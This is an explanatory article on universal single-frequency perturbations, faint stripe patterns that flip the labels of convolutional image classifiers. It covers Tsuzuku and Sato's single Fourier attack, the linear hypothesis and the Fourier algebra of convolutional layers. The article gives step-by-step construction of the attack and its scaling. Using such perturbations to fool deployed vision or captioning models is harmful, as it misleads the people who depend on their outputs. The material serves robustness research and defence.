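# Universal single-frequency perturbations that fool convolutional image classifiers

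## Universal perturbations, convolution and image frequencies

A universal single-frequency perturbation is a faint, regular pattern of stripes that often changes the label an image classifier gives to a photograph, whatever the photograph shows. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "school bus". The classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks, the standard kind in the 2010s.

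Tsuzuku and Sato reported the effect in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, a 2018 preprint published in 2019 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They added one wave pattern to photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, changing no colour value by more than 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. The pattern changed 62.3% of predictions by GoogLeNet, 63.5% by DenseNet, 68.5% by ResNet and 76.3% by VGG, four common network designs of the time. Random noise within the same limit changed between 14.9% and 19.7%. Tsuzuku and Sato judged that people would still classify the altered photographs the same way, but did not test this. Yin and colleagues also added such waves to images at about the same time, in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019).

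### Images and layers

A colour image is stored as a grid of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size used in the ImageNet tests above, has 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, and the last layer produces one score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the prediction.

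In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs, with a separate weight for each pair of input and output. A convolutional layer uses far fewer weights. It has a filter, a small grid of weights that is often 3 by 3. The layer lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the nine products and writes the sum into the matching place of an output grid. Then it moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the sum with the same nine weights. To turn one 32-by-32 grid into another, a fully connected layer needs 1,048,576 weights and a single filter needs nine. (Real convolutional layers take in several grids at once, called channels, and apply many filters side by side.)

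Both kinds of layer are linear, apart from a constant that many of them add at the end. Linearity means that the output for the sum of an image and a pattern is the sum of their separate outputs. Adding a fixed pattern therefore changes a linear layer's output in the same way for every image.

Networks also contain steps that break this rule. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Most networks also shrink the grid. A layer with a stride of 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time, so its output is half as wide and half as high. Pooling replaces each small block of numbers with a single one, such as their mean (average pooling), which is a linear operation, or the largest of them (max pooling), which is nonlinear.

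### Adversarial and universal perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, designed to make a model answer wrongly. Early attacks had to solve a new optimisation problem for each image, normally with full knowledge of the network. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one pattern could work on most photographs. Let k(x) be the label that a classifier gives to image x. A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a pattern v whose size stays below a chosen limit ξ and for which k(x + v) differs from k(x) with a probability of at least 1 − δ when x is drawn at random. Here δ is the share of failures that the attacker will accept.

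Their algorithm starts from a blank pattern and works through a set of images. Whenever the pattern fails to change an image's label, it finds the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern, and pulls the result back within the size limit. It makes several passes through the set, until the pattern changes the labels of enough images. With 10,000 training images and a limit of 10 brightness steps, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of predictions on 50,000 new images, depending on which of six networks was the target. A pattern made from only 500 training images, one for every two ImageNet categories, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions.

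The patterns also transferred between networks to some extent. A pattern computed for VGG-19 changed more than 53% of the predictions of each of the other five networks, while one computed for GoogLeNet changed between 39% and 46%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the patterns doubly universal, across images and networks.

These networks are now old, but universal perturbations have since been applied to newer systems. *CaptionFool* (2026) uses the same definition to attack models that write image captions, and *LAMP* (2026) trains universal perturbations limited to 12/255 against models that answer questions about several images at once.

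### Measuring size and success

The ℓ∞ size of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any single value. An ℓ∞ size of 20/255 means that no value moves by more than 20 of the 255 steps, although every value may move that far. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two measures can rank perturbations differently. A change of 255 steps to one colour value of one pixel has the largest possible ℓ∞ size and an ℓ2 norm of only 255. A change of 10 steps to each of the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture has an ℓ∞ size of 10 and an ℓ2 norm of about 3,880. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put the ℓ2 norm of an average ImageNet photograph at about 50,000, and limited their perturbations to 2,000 when they used this norm.

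Success needs a definition too. The fool ratio is the percentage of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added. It takes no account of whether either label is right. The error rate is the percentage of images with a wrong label. Five invented images show how far the two can part:

| Image | True label | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | dog |
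| 2 | dog | dog | dog |
| 3 | ship | truck | ship |
| 4 | bird | aeroplane | frog |
| 5 | horse | horse | deer |

Four of the five predictions changed, so the fool ratio is 80%. The error rate was 40% before the perturbation (images 3 and 4) and 60% after it (images 1, 4 and 5). Image 3 counts as a success for the attacker under the fool ratio even though the perturbation corrected its classification.

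Some authors use the same name for a different quantity. *SAIPAS* (2025), which attacks radar target recognition, defines the fooling rate as the share of correctly classified inputs that become wrong, which here is two out of three, or 67%. All these figures are equal for a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean images, and they differ more as its accuracy on those images falls. The distinction affects comparisons between the two original lines of work, because Tsuzuku and Sato report fool ratios while the maps in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* show test error.

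### Stripes and frequencies

Take a grey image whose brightness rises and falls as a smooth wave. It shows stripes, and a handful of numbers describe it completely: the contrast of the stripes (amplitude), their position (phase), their direction and their spacing. On an image of N by N pixels, the wave's value at row m and column n is

A cos(2π(im + jn)/N − φ),

where A is the amplitude and φ the phase. The pair (i, j) is the frequency: i counts the complete cycles from top to bottom and j those from left to right. On a 224-pixel image, frequency (0, 8) gives vertical stripes that repeat every 28 pixels. Frequency (8, 0) gives the same stripes lying horizontally, and (8, 8) makes them diagonal and somewhat closer together. The ratio of i to j fixes the direction. Frequency (0, 0) has no stripes at all and only shifts the brightness of the whole image.

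Low frequencies describe slow changes in brightness, such as a clear sky fading towards the horizon, and high frequencies describe rapid ones, such as the texture of fur. The highest frequency that an image 224 pixels wide can represent is 112 cycles across its width, at which bright and dark columns alternate one by one. A wave with 216 cycles has the same values at the pixels as a wave with 8. A chart that numbers the frequencies from 0 to 223 along each side therefore has the finest patterns in the middle and the coarsest in the corners. The sensitivity maps of Tsuzuku and Sato have this layout.

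Any image is a weighted sum of such waves, and the discrete Fourier transform calculates the weights. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, describe it as a change of coordinates that involves only rotations and reflections. Suppose an image has just two pixels, with brightness 7 and 1. Two pixels allow only two waves, a constant one and an alternating one. The constant wave has weight (7 + 1)/√2, about 5.66, and the alternating wave has weight (7 − 1)/√2, about 4.24. Either pair of numbers fully specifies the image. The vector they form also has the same length in both coordinate systems, since 7² + 1² = 50 and the squares of the two weights also add up to 50. For larger images the transform uses complex numbers, which record amplitude and phase together, but the geometry is the same. A perturbation therefore has the same ℓ2 norm in wave coordinates as in pixel coordinates,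 provided that the waves have unit length.

Switching from pixel to wave coordinates does change which perturbations look simple. A change to one pixel is a single number in pixel coordinates, but it spreads evenly over every frequency in wave coordinates. A single wave touches almost every pixel, but all its weight is at one frequency (together with a mirror-image partner that keeps the pixel values real). Someone who searches for harmful directions among pixels would therefore have no reason to notice a single wave.

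### The linear hypothesis

An explanation of why one perturbation might work on many images existed before anyone had computed a UAP with the algorithm above. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Earlier speculation had blamed extreme non-linearity. Their argument for linearity has three steps.

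Networks behave almost like linear classifiers. A linear classifier computes a score w·x, the sum of all input values times their weights, and a perturbation v adds w·v to it. If v may change each value by at most ε, it raises the score most by changing every value by ε, with the same sign as that value's weight. The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of inputs. The change to the score therefore grows in proportion to n, even though no input value changes by more than ε. With weights of magnitude 0.01 and a change of 1/255 to each value, the score moves by 0.03 on a 28-by-28 grey image and by 5.9 on a 224-by-224 colour image. Random noise is a much weaker attack because its effects on the score mostly cancel. Choosing the signs at random would typically move the score of the large image by only about 0.015.

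Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose components such as ReLUs because nearly linear networks are easier to train. As a test, they treated the network as linear around each image and moved every input value by ε in the direction that increased the training error. They called this the fast gradient sign method. With ε = 0.1, it raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

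The second step, that harmful perturbations align with the weights, follows from the same formula. The term w·v depends on the direction of the perturbation v but not on the image x, so a direction that works for one image has a good chance of working for others.

Finally, different models learn similar functions when they train for the same task, so they end up with similar weights and share their weak directions. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this hypothesis on handwritten digits by making adversarial examples for a deep network and showing them to a shallow linear classifier. When both models were wrong, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. A much less linear model agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. They wrote that the hypothesis did not account for all the mistakes that models have in common.

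The linear hypothesis fails if taken literally. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), Sotoudeh and Thakur found that an image and its adversarial version do not fall into the same region, and that the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction. They concluded that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation. A weaker reading still seems possible, in which the slope at the image remains a useful guide after the path has left the first region, since the fast gradient sign method does work. The slope can then suggest where to look for harmful directions, but it guarantees nothing about any particular label.

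The weaker reading implies that images and networks share sensitive directions, but it doesn't identify those directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had good evidence that they exist. For many images, they computed the smallest perturbation that changed the label on CaffeNet, one of their six networks, and found that these perturbations clustered in a small part of the space. A random vector with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 changed 10% of predictions, while a random vector of the same norm drawn from the cluster's 100 most important directions changed nearly 38%. But those 100 directions came from one network and have no simple description.

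Tsuzuku and Sato proposed that, for convolutional networks, the perturbation directions shared across images include single waves, because a linear convolution changes the strength and phase of a wave but not its frequency. This does not determine which waves fool a network. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, later found that the sensitive frequencies depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture.

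## How a single-frequency perturbation is built

Tsuzuku and Sato named their method the single Fourier attack (SFA). Its only settings are two whole numbers, i and j, for the frequency, and a number for the strength. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, by comparison, have a separate adjustable value for every number in the picture. An attacker still has to find a frequency that works, and the simplest way is to try every one on a batch of images. With i and j chosen, the procedure is short:

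1. Compute the complex wave with frequency (i, j).
2. Add its mirror-image partner, at frequency (N − i, N − j), so that the sum contains only real numbers.
3. Scale the sum to the chosen size and add it to the red, green and blue channels alike.
4. Clip the result: any value below 0 or above 1 moves back to the nearest limit. (Pixel values here run from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255.)

### From a complex wave to real stripes

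The Fourier transform's wave for frequency (i, j) has the value cos θ + I sin θ at row m and column n, where θ = 2π(im + jn)/N and I is the imaginary unit. (The published pseudocode uses i for both the imaginary unit and the frequency index.) Pixel values must be real, so this wave cannot be added directly to a photograph.

At frequency (N − i, N − j) the angle is 2π(m + n) − θ, a whole number of full turns minus θ. The partner wave is therefore cos θ − I sin θ, the complex conjugate of the first: it has the same real part and the opposite imaginary part. Tsuzuku and Sato prove the general rule behind this step. A grid contains only real numbers if and only if its Fourier weights at (i, j) and (N − i, N − j) are conjugates of each other, for every such pair. Their algorithm uses the weights 1 + I and 1 − I:

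(1 + I)(cos θ + I sin θ) = (cos θ − sin θ) + I(cos θ + sin θ)

(1 − I)(cos θ − I sin θ) = (cos θ − sin θ) − I(cos θ + sin θ)

The imaginary parts cancel and the sum is 2(cos θ − sin θ). This still looks like two waves, but a cosine and a sine of the same frequency always merge into one wave, and here

cos θ − sin θ = √2 cos(θ + π/4).

The pattern is a single cosine with its phase fixed at an eighth of a cycle. Other conjugate weights would give the same stripes in a different position; weights of 1 and 1, for example, produce 2 cos θ. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, prove the converse, that the Fourier transform of a plane cosine wave has exactly two symmetrically placed components.

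An image 8 pixels wide is small enough to work through by hand. At frequency (0, 1) every row of the pattern is the same, and the second line below scales it to an ℓ∞ size of 10/255:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos θ − sin θ | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1.41 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Change in brightness steps | 7.1 | 0 | −7.1 | −10 | −7.1 | 0 | 7.1 | 10 |

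Entering (N − i, N − j) instead of (i, j) swaps the two weights and gives 2(cos θ + sin θ), which is the same set of stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The sensitivity maps of Tsuzuku and Sato have a cell for every (i, j), so they test nearly every set of stripes twice, at two phases. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's function *rai_toolbox.augmentations.fourier.generate_fourier_bases* produces each set only once, so it returns five patterns for a 3-by-3 grid of nine frequencies.

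All three colour channels receive the same pattern, so the stripes lighten and darken the photograph without tinting it, except where values are clipped to stay between 0 and 255. If a patch of pale sky has the value 250 in every channel and the wave has a size of 10, the dark stripes lower the sky to 240, but the bright ones raise it only to 255. Clipping can only shrink a change, so the limit on the ℓ∞ size still holds. However, the pattern that reaches the network differs slightly from image to image, and it is no longer a pure wave in very bright or very dark areas.

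### Setting the size

Tsuzuku and Sato define each one-dimensional wave with a factor of 1/√N, and the two-dimensional wave is a product of two of these. The formula as printed therefore has a peak of 2√2 ε/N, not ε, although the pseudocode calls its strength setting ε the "size of perturbation". On a 224-pixel image the peak is about ε/79, so an ℓ∞ size of 20/255 needs an ε of about 6.2.

*Absum* (Kanai, Ida and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a defence against the attack, gives the same formula without the factor of 1/√N, so the peak becomes 2√2 ε. It sets ε to 10/255 on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. Taken literally, this formula gives a wave that peaks at about 28/255, compared with 0.9/255 for Tsuzuku and Sato's formula at the same ε. Both groups probably meant ε as the final ℓ∞ size, since Tsuzuku and Sato state their limits in that norm and a wave of 0.9/255 would be less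 than one brightness step.

Anyone rebuilding the attack can avoid the problem by ignoring ε and instead computing cos θ − sin θ at every pixel, dividing by the largest absolute value, and multiplying by the desired size. Dividing by √2, the theoretical peak, can make the perturbation too small, because the wave's peak may fall between pixels. At frequency (0, 56) on a 224-pixel image, cos θ − sin θ repeats the values 1, −1, −1, 1 and never reaches √2, so a wave with a nominal size of 20/255 would change no pixel by more than about 14/255. The shortfall is far smaller at most frequencies, and at (0, 8) it is 0.6%.

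### Moving the pattern

Tsuzuku and Sato describe their perturbations as shift-invariant. Moving the pattern down by a rows and right by b columns replaces θ with θ − 2π(ia + jb)/N. The number subtracted is the same at every pixel, so only the phase changes, while the frequency, stripe direction and contrast stay the same. The wave completes a whole number of cycles across the image, so the part shifted off one edge re-enters at the opposite edge without a seam.

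Shifting a single-frequency perturbation can change the pattern, but every shifted copy is a mixture of the same two patterns, cos θ and sin θ, in different proportions. At frequency (0, 8) on a 224-pixel image, a shift of 28 columns, or any vertical shift, leaves the stripes unchanged, while a shift of 14 columns swaps the bright and dark stripes. The shifted copies of a perturbation made of many waves can't be built from so few patterns, because a single shift changes the phase of each wave by a different amount. For example, a shift of 14 columns inverts a wave with 8 cycles but leaves a wave with 16 cycles unchanged.

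An attacker therefore does not need to align the stripes carefully with the photograph, provided the network reacts about equally to all phases. This does not follow from the algebra. A ReLU treats positive and negative inputs differently, so bright stripes in one place may not have the same effect as dark stripes there.

### The version with a fixed ℓ2 norm

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin and colleagues instead start with a real-valued grid U for each frequency. U has an ℓ2 norm of 1 and at most two non-zero Fourier coefficients, at (i, j) and its mirror position. They add r·v·U to each colour channel independently, where v is the chosen norm and r is randomly +1 or −1.

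Flipping the sign of a wave moves it by half a cycle. Error rates measured with random signs therefore average over two opposite phases, whereas Tsuzuku and Sato use one phase throughout. If each channel has its own random sign, the stripes are grey only when all three signs agree, which happens in a quarter of cases. Otherwise they are coloured, for instance red alternating with cyan. Kanai and colleagues wrote that the two groups had proposed the same attack. The waves are the same, but with random signs an image receives one of up to eight related patterns, so the perturbation is not universal in the strict sense of one fixed pattern for every input.

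The two groups also state sizes in different norms. The average of cos² over whole cycles is 1/2, so a wave of amplitude A on a channel of N by N pixels has an ℓ2 norm of

√(N² · A²/2) = AN/√2.

In the 8-pixel example with an amplitude of 10, the squared changes in each row add up to 400. The eight rows total 3,200, and the square root is 56.6, or 10 × 8/√2. The formula holds at every frequency except the uniform shift (0, 0) and, on images with an even width, the patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. In these cases every pixel changes by the same amount, and the norm is that amount times N.

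Turning the formula round gives A = √2 v/N. One ambiguity remains, because v could be the norm of the wave in each channel or the norm of the whole three-channel perturbation. In the second case the amplitude is smaller by a factor of √3. The following conversions are arithmetic from the norms that Yin and colleagues report, on pixel values from 0 to 1:

| Images | ℓ2 norm v | Amplitude if v applies to each channel | Amplitude if v covers all three channels |
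|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | 4 | 45/255 | 26/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels wide | 15.7 | 25/255 | 15/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels wide | 24 | 39/255 | 22/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels wide | 40 | 64/255 | 37/255 |

The per-channel reading is the more likely one. In a related experiment with filtered noise, Yin and colleagues say explicitly that they normalised the noise in each channel. The documentation of their released code, *Generate Fourier heat maps of image classification models*, describes each wave as a grid with a height and a width but no colour dimension, and gives the norm as that of the wave, though it does not say how the norm applies to colour images. Vaish and colleagues, who reused the method, also treat the channels separately, giving each its own v and its own r. (Their r is any number between −1 and 1, which makes most of the waves weaker than v suggests.)

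On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues used waves at least two and a half times as strong as the 10/255 used by Tsuzuku and Sato, and probably four and a half times as strong. The higher estimate corresponds to an amplitude of 45/255, which puts 90 brightness steps between the brightest and darkest points of the wave, over a third of the full range. On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used 10/255 and 20/255, while Yin and colleagues used a norm of 15.7 for their main maps. If that norm applies to each channel, their waves were somewhat stronger than both of Tsuzuku and Sato's. If it covers the whole image, their strength was between the two. Some of the difference between the two sets of results may therefore come from the strength of the waves.

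### The signed variant

Tsuzuku and Sato also tested a version that keeps only the sign of the wave, which they called signed SFA (SSFA). Each pixel rises by the full permitted amount where the wave is positive and falls by that amount where it is negative. At frequency (0, 8) on a 224-pixel image, this produces flat bands 14 columns wide, alternately lighter and darker. At the highest diagonal frequency, it produces a chessboard of single pixels.

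A smooth wave reaches the ℓ∞ limit only at its crests and troughs. The square wave reaches it at every pixel, as the fast gradient sign method does, so its ℓ2 norm is √2 times that of the smooth wave. On a 224×224-pixel colour image with a limit of 10 brightness steps, the smooth wave has an ℓ2 norm of about 2,740 and the square wave about 3,880, the most the limit allows. Uniform random noise within the same limit has a norm of only about 2,240, which puts it at a slight disadvantage as a control when perturbations are compared at equal ℓ∞ size.

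A square wave is also a sum of smooth waves:

sign(cos θ) = (4/π)(cos θ − ⅓ cos 3θ + ⅕ cos 5θ − …).

The first term, the fundamental, has the original frequency. Its amplitude is 4/π times that of the smooth wave with the same ℓ∞ size, or about 27% higher. The other terms are harmonics at three times the original frequency, five times and so on. The fundamental accounts for about 81% of the squared ℓ2 norm and the third harmonic for another 9%. For the bands at (0, 8), the harmonics are at (0, 24), (0, 40) and so on. SSFA is therefore generally not a single Fourier direction, or one of the waves of Yin and colleagues, which have at most two non-zero Fourier weights.

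Tsuzuku and Sato found that taking the sign of the smooth wave, which turns it into a square wave, sometimes raised the fool ratio. The increase could come from the square wave's stronger fundamental or its added harmonics, and a comparison at equal ℓ∞ norm cannot separate the two. A fairer test of the harmonics would match the fundamentals by comparing a square wave of amplitude 7.9/255 with a smooth wave of amplitude 10/255. At equal ℓ2 norm, the square wave's fundamental is instead about 10% weaker than the smooth wave.

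These ratios apply to coarse stripes, which have many pixels per cycle. At (0, 56) the smooth wave takes only two values, 1 and −1, so SFA and SSFA produce the same pattern when scaled to the same ℓ∞ norm.

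## Why convolution treats sinusoids specially

Every linear layer amplifies some input patterns more than others. In a fully connected layer, these patterns can look like anything because each depends on the whole weight matrix. In a convolutional layer, they are single-frequency waves if the filter moves one pixel at a time and the edges of the image wrap around. Training changes how much the layer amplifies or shrinks each wave, but it cannot replace the waves with other patterns. Tsuzuku and Sato based their attack on this property, which holds even for a single row of pixels.

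### A row of eight pixels

The filter (−1, 2, −1) doubles each pixel and subtracts its two neighbours. With wrap-around edges, the left neighbour of the first pixel is the last pixel. If the input is a wave with two cycles, (1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, 0), the first output is −0 + 2 − 0 = 2, the second is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, and the whole row is (2, 0, −2, 0, 2, 0, −2, 0). This is the same wave at twice the height, so the filter has a gain of 2 at frequency 2.

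Most patterns change shape when they pass through a filter. A single bright pixel, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), comes out as (0, 0, −1, 2, −1, 0, 0, 0), which is not a multiple of the input. A sinusoid keeps its shape because a filter only adds up weighted copies of its input, each shifted by a pixel or so. Shifting a sinusoid changes only its phase, and adding sinusoids of one frequency always gives another sinusoid of that frequency.

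Complex notation gives the exact factor. Let the wave be xₙ = e^(Iθn) with θ = 2πk/N, where k is the frequency and I the imaginary unit. Its right-hand neighbour is then e^(Iθ) xₙ and its left-hand neighbour e^(−Iθ) xₙ, so a filter (a, b, c) produces

a xₙ₋₁ + b xₙ + c xₙ₊₁ = (a e^(−Iθ) + b + c e^(Iθ)) xₙ.

The bracket does not contain n, so it is the same at every pixel. Its magnitude is the gain, and its angle is how far the filter shifts the wave. When a = c, the bracket is the real number b + 2a cos θ. An asymmetric filter such as (−1, 0, 1) also shifts the wave. It turns (1, 0, −1, 0, …) into (0, −2, 0, 2, …), which has twice the amplitude and is shifted by a quarter of a cycle. At frequency 0, the gain is the absolute value of the sum of the weights.

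The table compares (−1, 2, −1) with the averaging filter (1, 2, 1)/4. Frequencies 5, 6 and 7 are mirror images of 3, 2 and 1 and have the same gains.

| Frequency | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of (−1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0.59 | 2 | 3.41 | 4 |
| Gain of (1, 2, 1)/4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Gain of both, one after the other | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The filter (−1, 2, −1) removes uniform brightness and quadruples the finest wave, which alternates from one pixel to the next, while the averaging filter keeps uniform brightness and removes that wave. When one filter follows the other, their gains multiply, because the second scales the output of the first. The combined gain is largest at frequency 2, where neither filter has its own largest gain. An attacker who examined only the layer with (−1, 2, −1) would choose the finest wave, frequency 4, and the averaging layer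 would erase the perturbation.

### The matrix behind the filter

The same filter can be written as an 8-by-8 matrix with top row (2, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, −1). Each later row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front. A matrix with this pattern is called circulant. All circulant matrices of the same size share the Fourier waves as eigenvectors, which are inputs that a matrix only multiplies by a number. Two filters differ only in the numbers by which they multiply these waves.

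The singular value decomposition of any matrix gives a set of perpendicular input directions, the right singular vectors, that the matrix sends to perpendicular output directions. The matrix scales each of these vectors by a factor called its singular value. No input grows by more than the largest singular value, so the vector with that value, the leading singular vector, can be the worst noise for a linear layer, as Kanai and colleagues put it. For a circulant matrix, the waves serve as right singular vectors and the gains are the singular values.

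Sometimes mixtures of waves can also serve as singular vectors. In the last row of the table, frequencies 1 and 3 both have a gain of 0.5, so any mixture of the two also has a gain of 0.5 and is an equally good singular vector. Tsuzuku and Sato therefore state that one "can choose" singular vectors that are waves. Every wave also has the same gain as its mirror-image partner. This suits the attack because the sum of the two is a real-valued pattern of stripes with the same gain at every phase.

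"Enlarges most" here is measured in the ℓ2 norm, but the attack is limited in the ℓ∞ norm. So even for one linear layer, the leading wave may not be the most damaging pattern within that limit.

### Images and colour channels

To apply the same algebra to an image, stack its N² pixels in one long column. A filter then becomes an N²-by-N² matrix that contains only zeros and copies of the filter's weights. The matrix consists of circulant blocks, and the blocks themselves follow a circulant arrangement, hence the name doubly block circulant. Its singular vectors are the two-dimensional waves. If K(p, q) is the weight p rows below and q columns to the right of the filter's centre, the gain at frequency (i, j) is

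|Σ K(p, q) e^(2πI(ip + jq)/N)|,

with the sum running over all positions in the filter. This is the magnitude of the filter's own Fourier transform.

For example, the 3-by-3 filter with rows (−1, 2, −1), (−2, 4, −2) and (−1, 2, −1), all divided by 4, averages vertically with (1, 2, 1)/4 and takes differences horizontally with (−1, 2, −1). Its gain is therefore the product of two entries from the table above. On an 8-by-8 grid, the gain is 1 × 4 = 4 at (0, 4), the finest vertical stripes, 0.5 × 2 = 1 at (2, 2), and 0 at (4, 4), the chessboard.

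These facts about single filters come from textbooks on signal processing and linear algebra. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) extended them to layers with many channels in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, because they wanted to train networks more stably. Tsuzuku and Sato credit that paper for the decomposition. Sedghi, Gupta and Long note that Bibi and colleagues independently discovered a result closely related to their main one.

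A layer with several channels has one filter for every pair of input and output channels. If every input channel contains a wave of frequency w, with its own strength and phase, each filter changes only the strength and phase. Every output channel is then a sum of waves of frequency w, which is itself a wave of frequency w. If the vector a lists the strengths and phases in the input channels, then G(w)a lists those in the output channels, where G(w) is a small matrix of the complex factors by which the filters multiply a wave of frequency w.

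Each frequency w has its own matrix G(w). A right singular vector of the whole layer is a wave of frequency w multiplied, channel by channel, by a right singular vector of G(w). The layer's singular values are the singular values of all the G(w) matrices combined. For a stride-1 layer that takes in a 224-by-224 colour image, a matrix with 150,528 columns breaks up into 50,176 matrices with three columns each. For an N-by-N input with m channels in and m out, Sedghi and colleagues estimate that finding all the singular values directly takes on the order of N⁶m³ operations. Their method takes on the order of N²m²(m + log N) and can be written in two lines of code.

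The channel weights affect how strongly the layer responds to a sinusoid. Suppose the earlier row of eight pixels has three colours, and one output channel applies (−1, 2, −1) to red, the negative of that filter to green, and nothing to blue. At frequency 2, G(w) is the single row (2, −2, 0). Grey stripes have equal strength in all three colours, so their red and green contributions cancel and the output is zero. Stripes with channel weights (1, −1, 0)/√2, which alternate between red and green, have a gain of about 2.83, the largest possible at this frequency.

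The structural argument therefore yields both a frequency and its best mix of colours, whereas the single Fourier attack always adds the same wave to all three channels. A network could be sensitive to coloured stripes at some frequency and still appear robust at that frequency in Tsuzuku and Sato's sensitivity maps. Yin and colleagues randomise the sign of the wave in each channel, which covers a few more colour mixes, but not all.

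This algebra does not make any frequency more dangerous than another. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, used the same division by frequency to study layers with random weights. They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%, all the singular values of a wide layer lie between two positive constants that do not depend on the grid size, though the constants may be some way apart. The theorem requires the number of channels to grow with the logarithm of the grid size, so it suits wide inner layers better than a first layer with three colour channels. A strong preference for particular frequencies in a wide layer would have to come from training.

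Trained layers have very unequal singular values. Sedghi and colleagues computed them for a ResNet released with TensorFlow and found the largest in the layers closest to the input. Most of the layers they examined had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more, so a single layer can preserve or amplify thousands of perpendicular patterns.

### Stacked layers, skip connections and normalisation

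Tsuzuku and Sato extended the argument from one layer to larger parts of a network in five propositions. All five assume wrap-around edges and leave out ReLUs and other nonlinear steps.

Proposition 1 writes a convolutional layer M as a product of three matrices:

M = (I_out ⊗ Q) L (I_in ⊗ Q)ᴴ.

Read from right to left, the formula converts every input channel from pixels to waves, mixes the channels at each frequency separately, and converts the result back to pixels. The columns of Q are the waves, ᴴ marks the conjugate transpose, and ⊗ with an identity matrix applies the conversion to each channel. L contains a diagonal matrix for each pair of channels, and the entries for frequency w from all these matrices form G(w). The proof follows Sedghi and colleagues in using the fact that every filter has a doubly block circulant matrix, which becomes diagonal in wave coordinates.

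Proposition 2 covers any number of successive stride-1 layers. Each layer converts its output from waves back to pixels, and the next layer's conversion to waves cancels this. Only the product of the L matrices remains between the outermost conversions, and it still keeps the frequencies separate. The right singular vectors of the whole stack can therefore be single waves with suitable channel weights. With one channel, the gains multiply, as in the eight-pixel example. With several channels, the small matrices multiply, and the product of their largest singular values is only an upper limit on the stack's gain. The stack reaches this limit when each layer outputs exactly the channel mix that the next layer amplifies most.

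In Proposition 3 a skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to its output, as in ResNet. The block must have as many output channels as input channels. Copying the input is a convolution with a filter that has a 1 at its centre and zeros elsewhere. The skip connection therefore changes the block's matrix from M to M + I and each G(w) to G(w) + I. The waves remain singular vectors, but their order can change. Adding a skip connection to the two stacked filters raises their gains from 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 to 1, 1.5, 2, 1.5, 1. If one of the filters has the opposite sign, the gains become 1, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 1, removing the wave that had the largest gain without the skip connection.

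Proposition 4 deals with normalisation layers. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a measure of its spread. During training it takes both from the current batch of images, but at test time it uses stored values, so it multiplies each channel by a fixed number and adds a constant. Multiplying the filter weights by that number has the same effect, so the convolution and normalisation layers together are equivalent to one convolution. Subtracting the output for the clean image from the output for the perturbed one cancels the constant. The proof would not cover a layer that calculates its mean and spread from each image, because the multiplier would then depend on the input.

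### Stride and aliasing

A layer with a stride of 2 gives the same result as a stride-1 layer followed by a step that keeps every second output. This sampling step can make different waves indistinguishable, an effect known as aliasing. Two waves on eight pixels show how:

| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
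| Frequency 3 | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |

The waves differ only in the odd columns. Columns 0, 2, 4 and 6 contain 1, 0, −1, 0 in both waves, so no later layer can use these four numbers to tell them apart.

In general, complex waves merge when their frequencies differ by a multiple of N/s, where s is the stride. With N = 8 and s = 2, the pairs are 0 and 4, 1 and 5, 2 and 6, and 3 and 7. Frequency 5 is the mirror image of 3, which is why the real waves in the table merge. The finest wave, frequency 4, equals 1 in every even column, so sampling turns it into uniform brightness.

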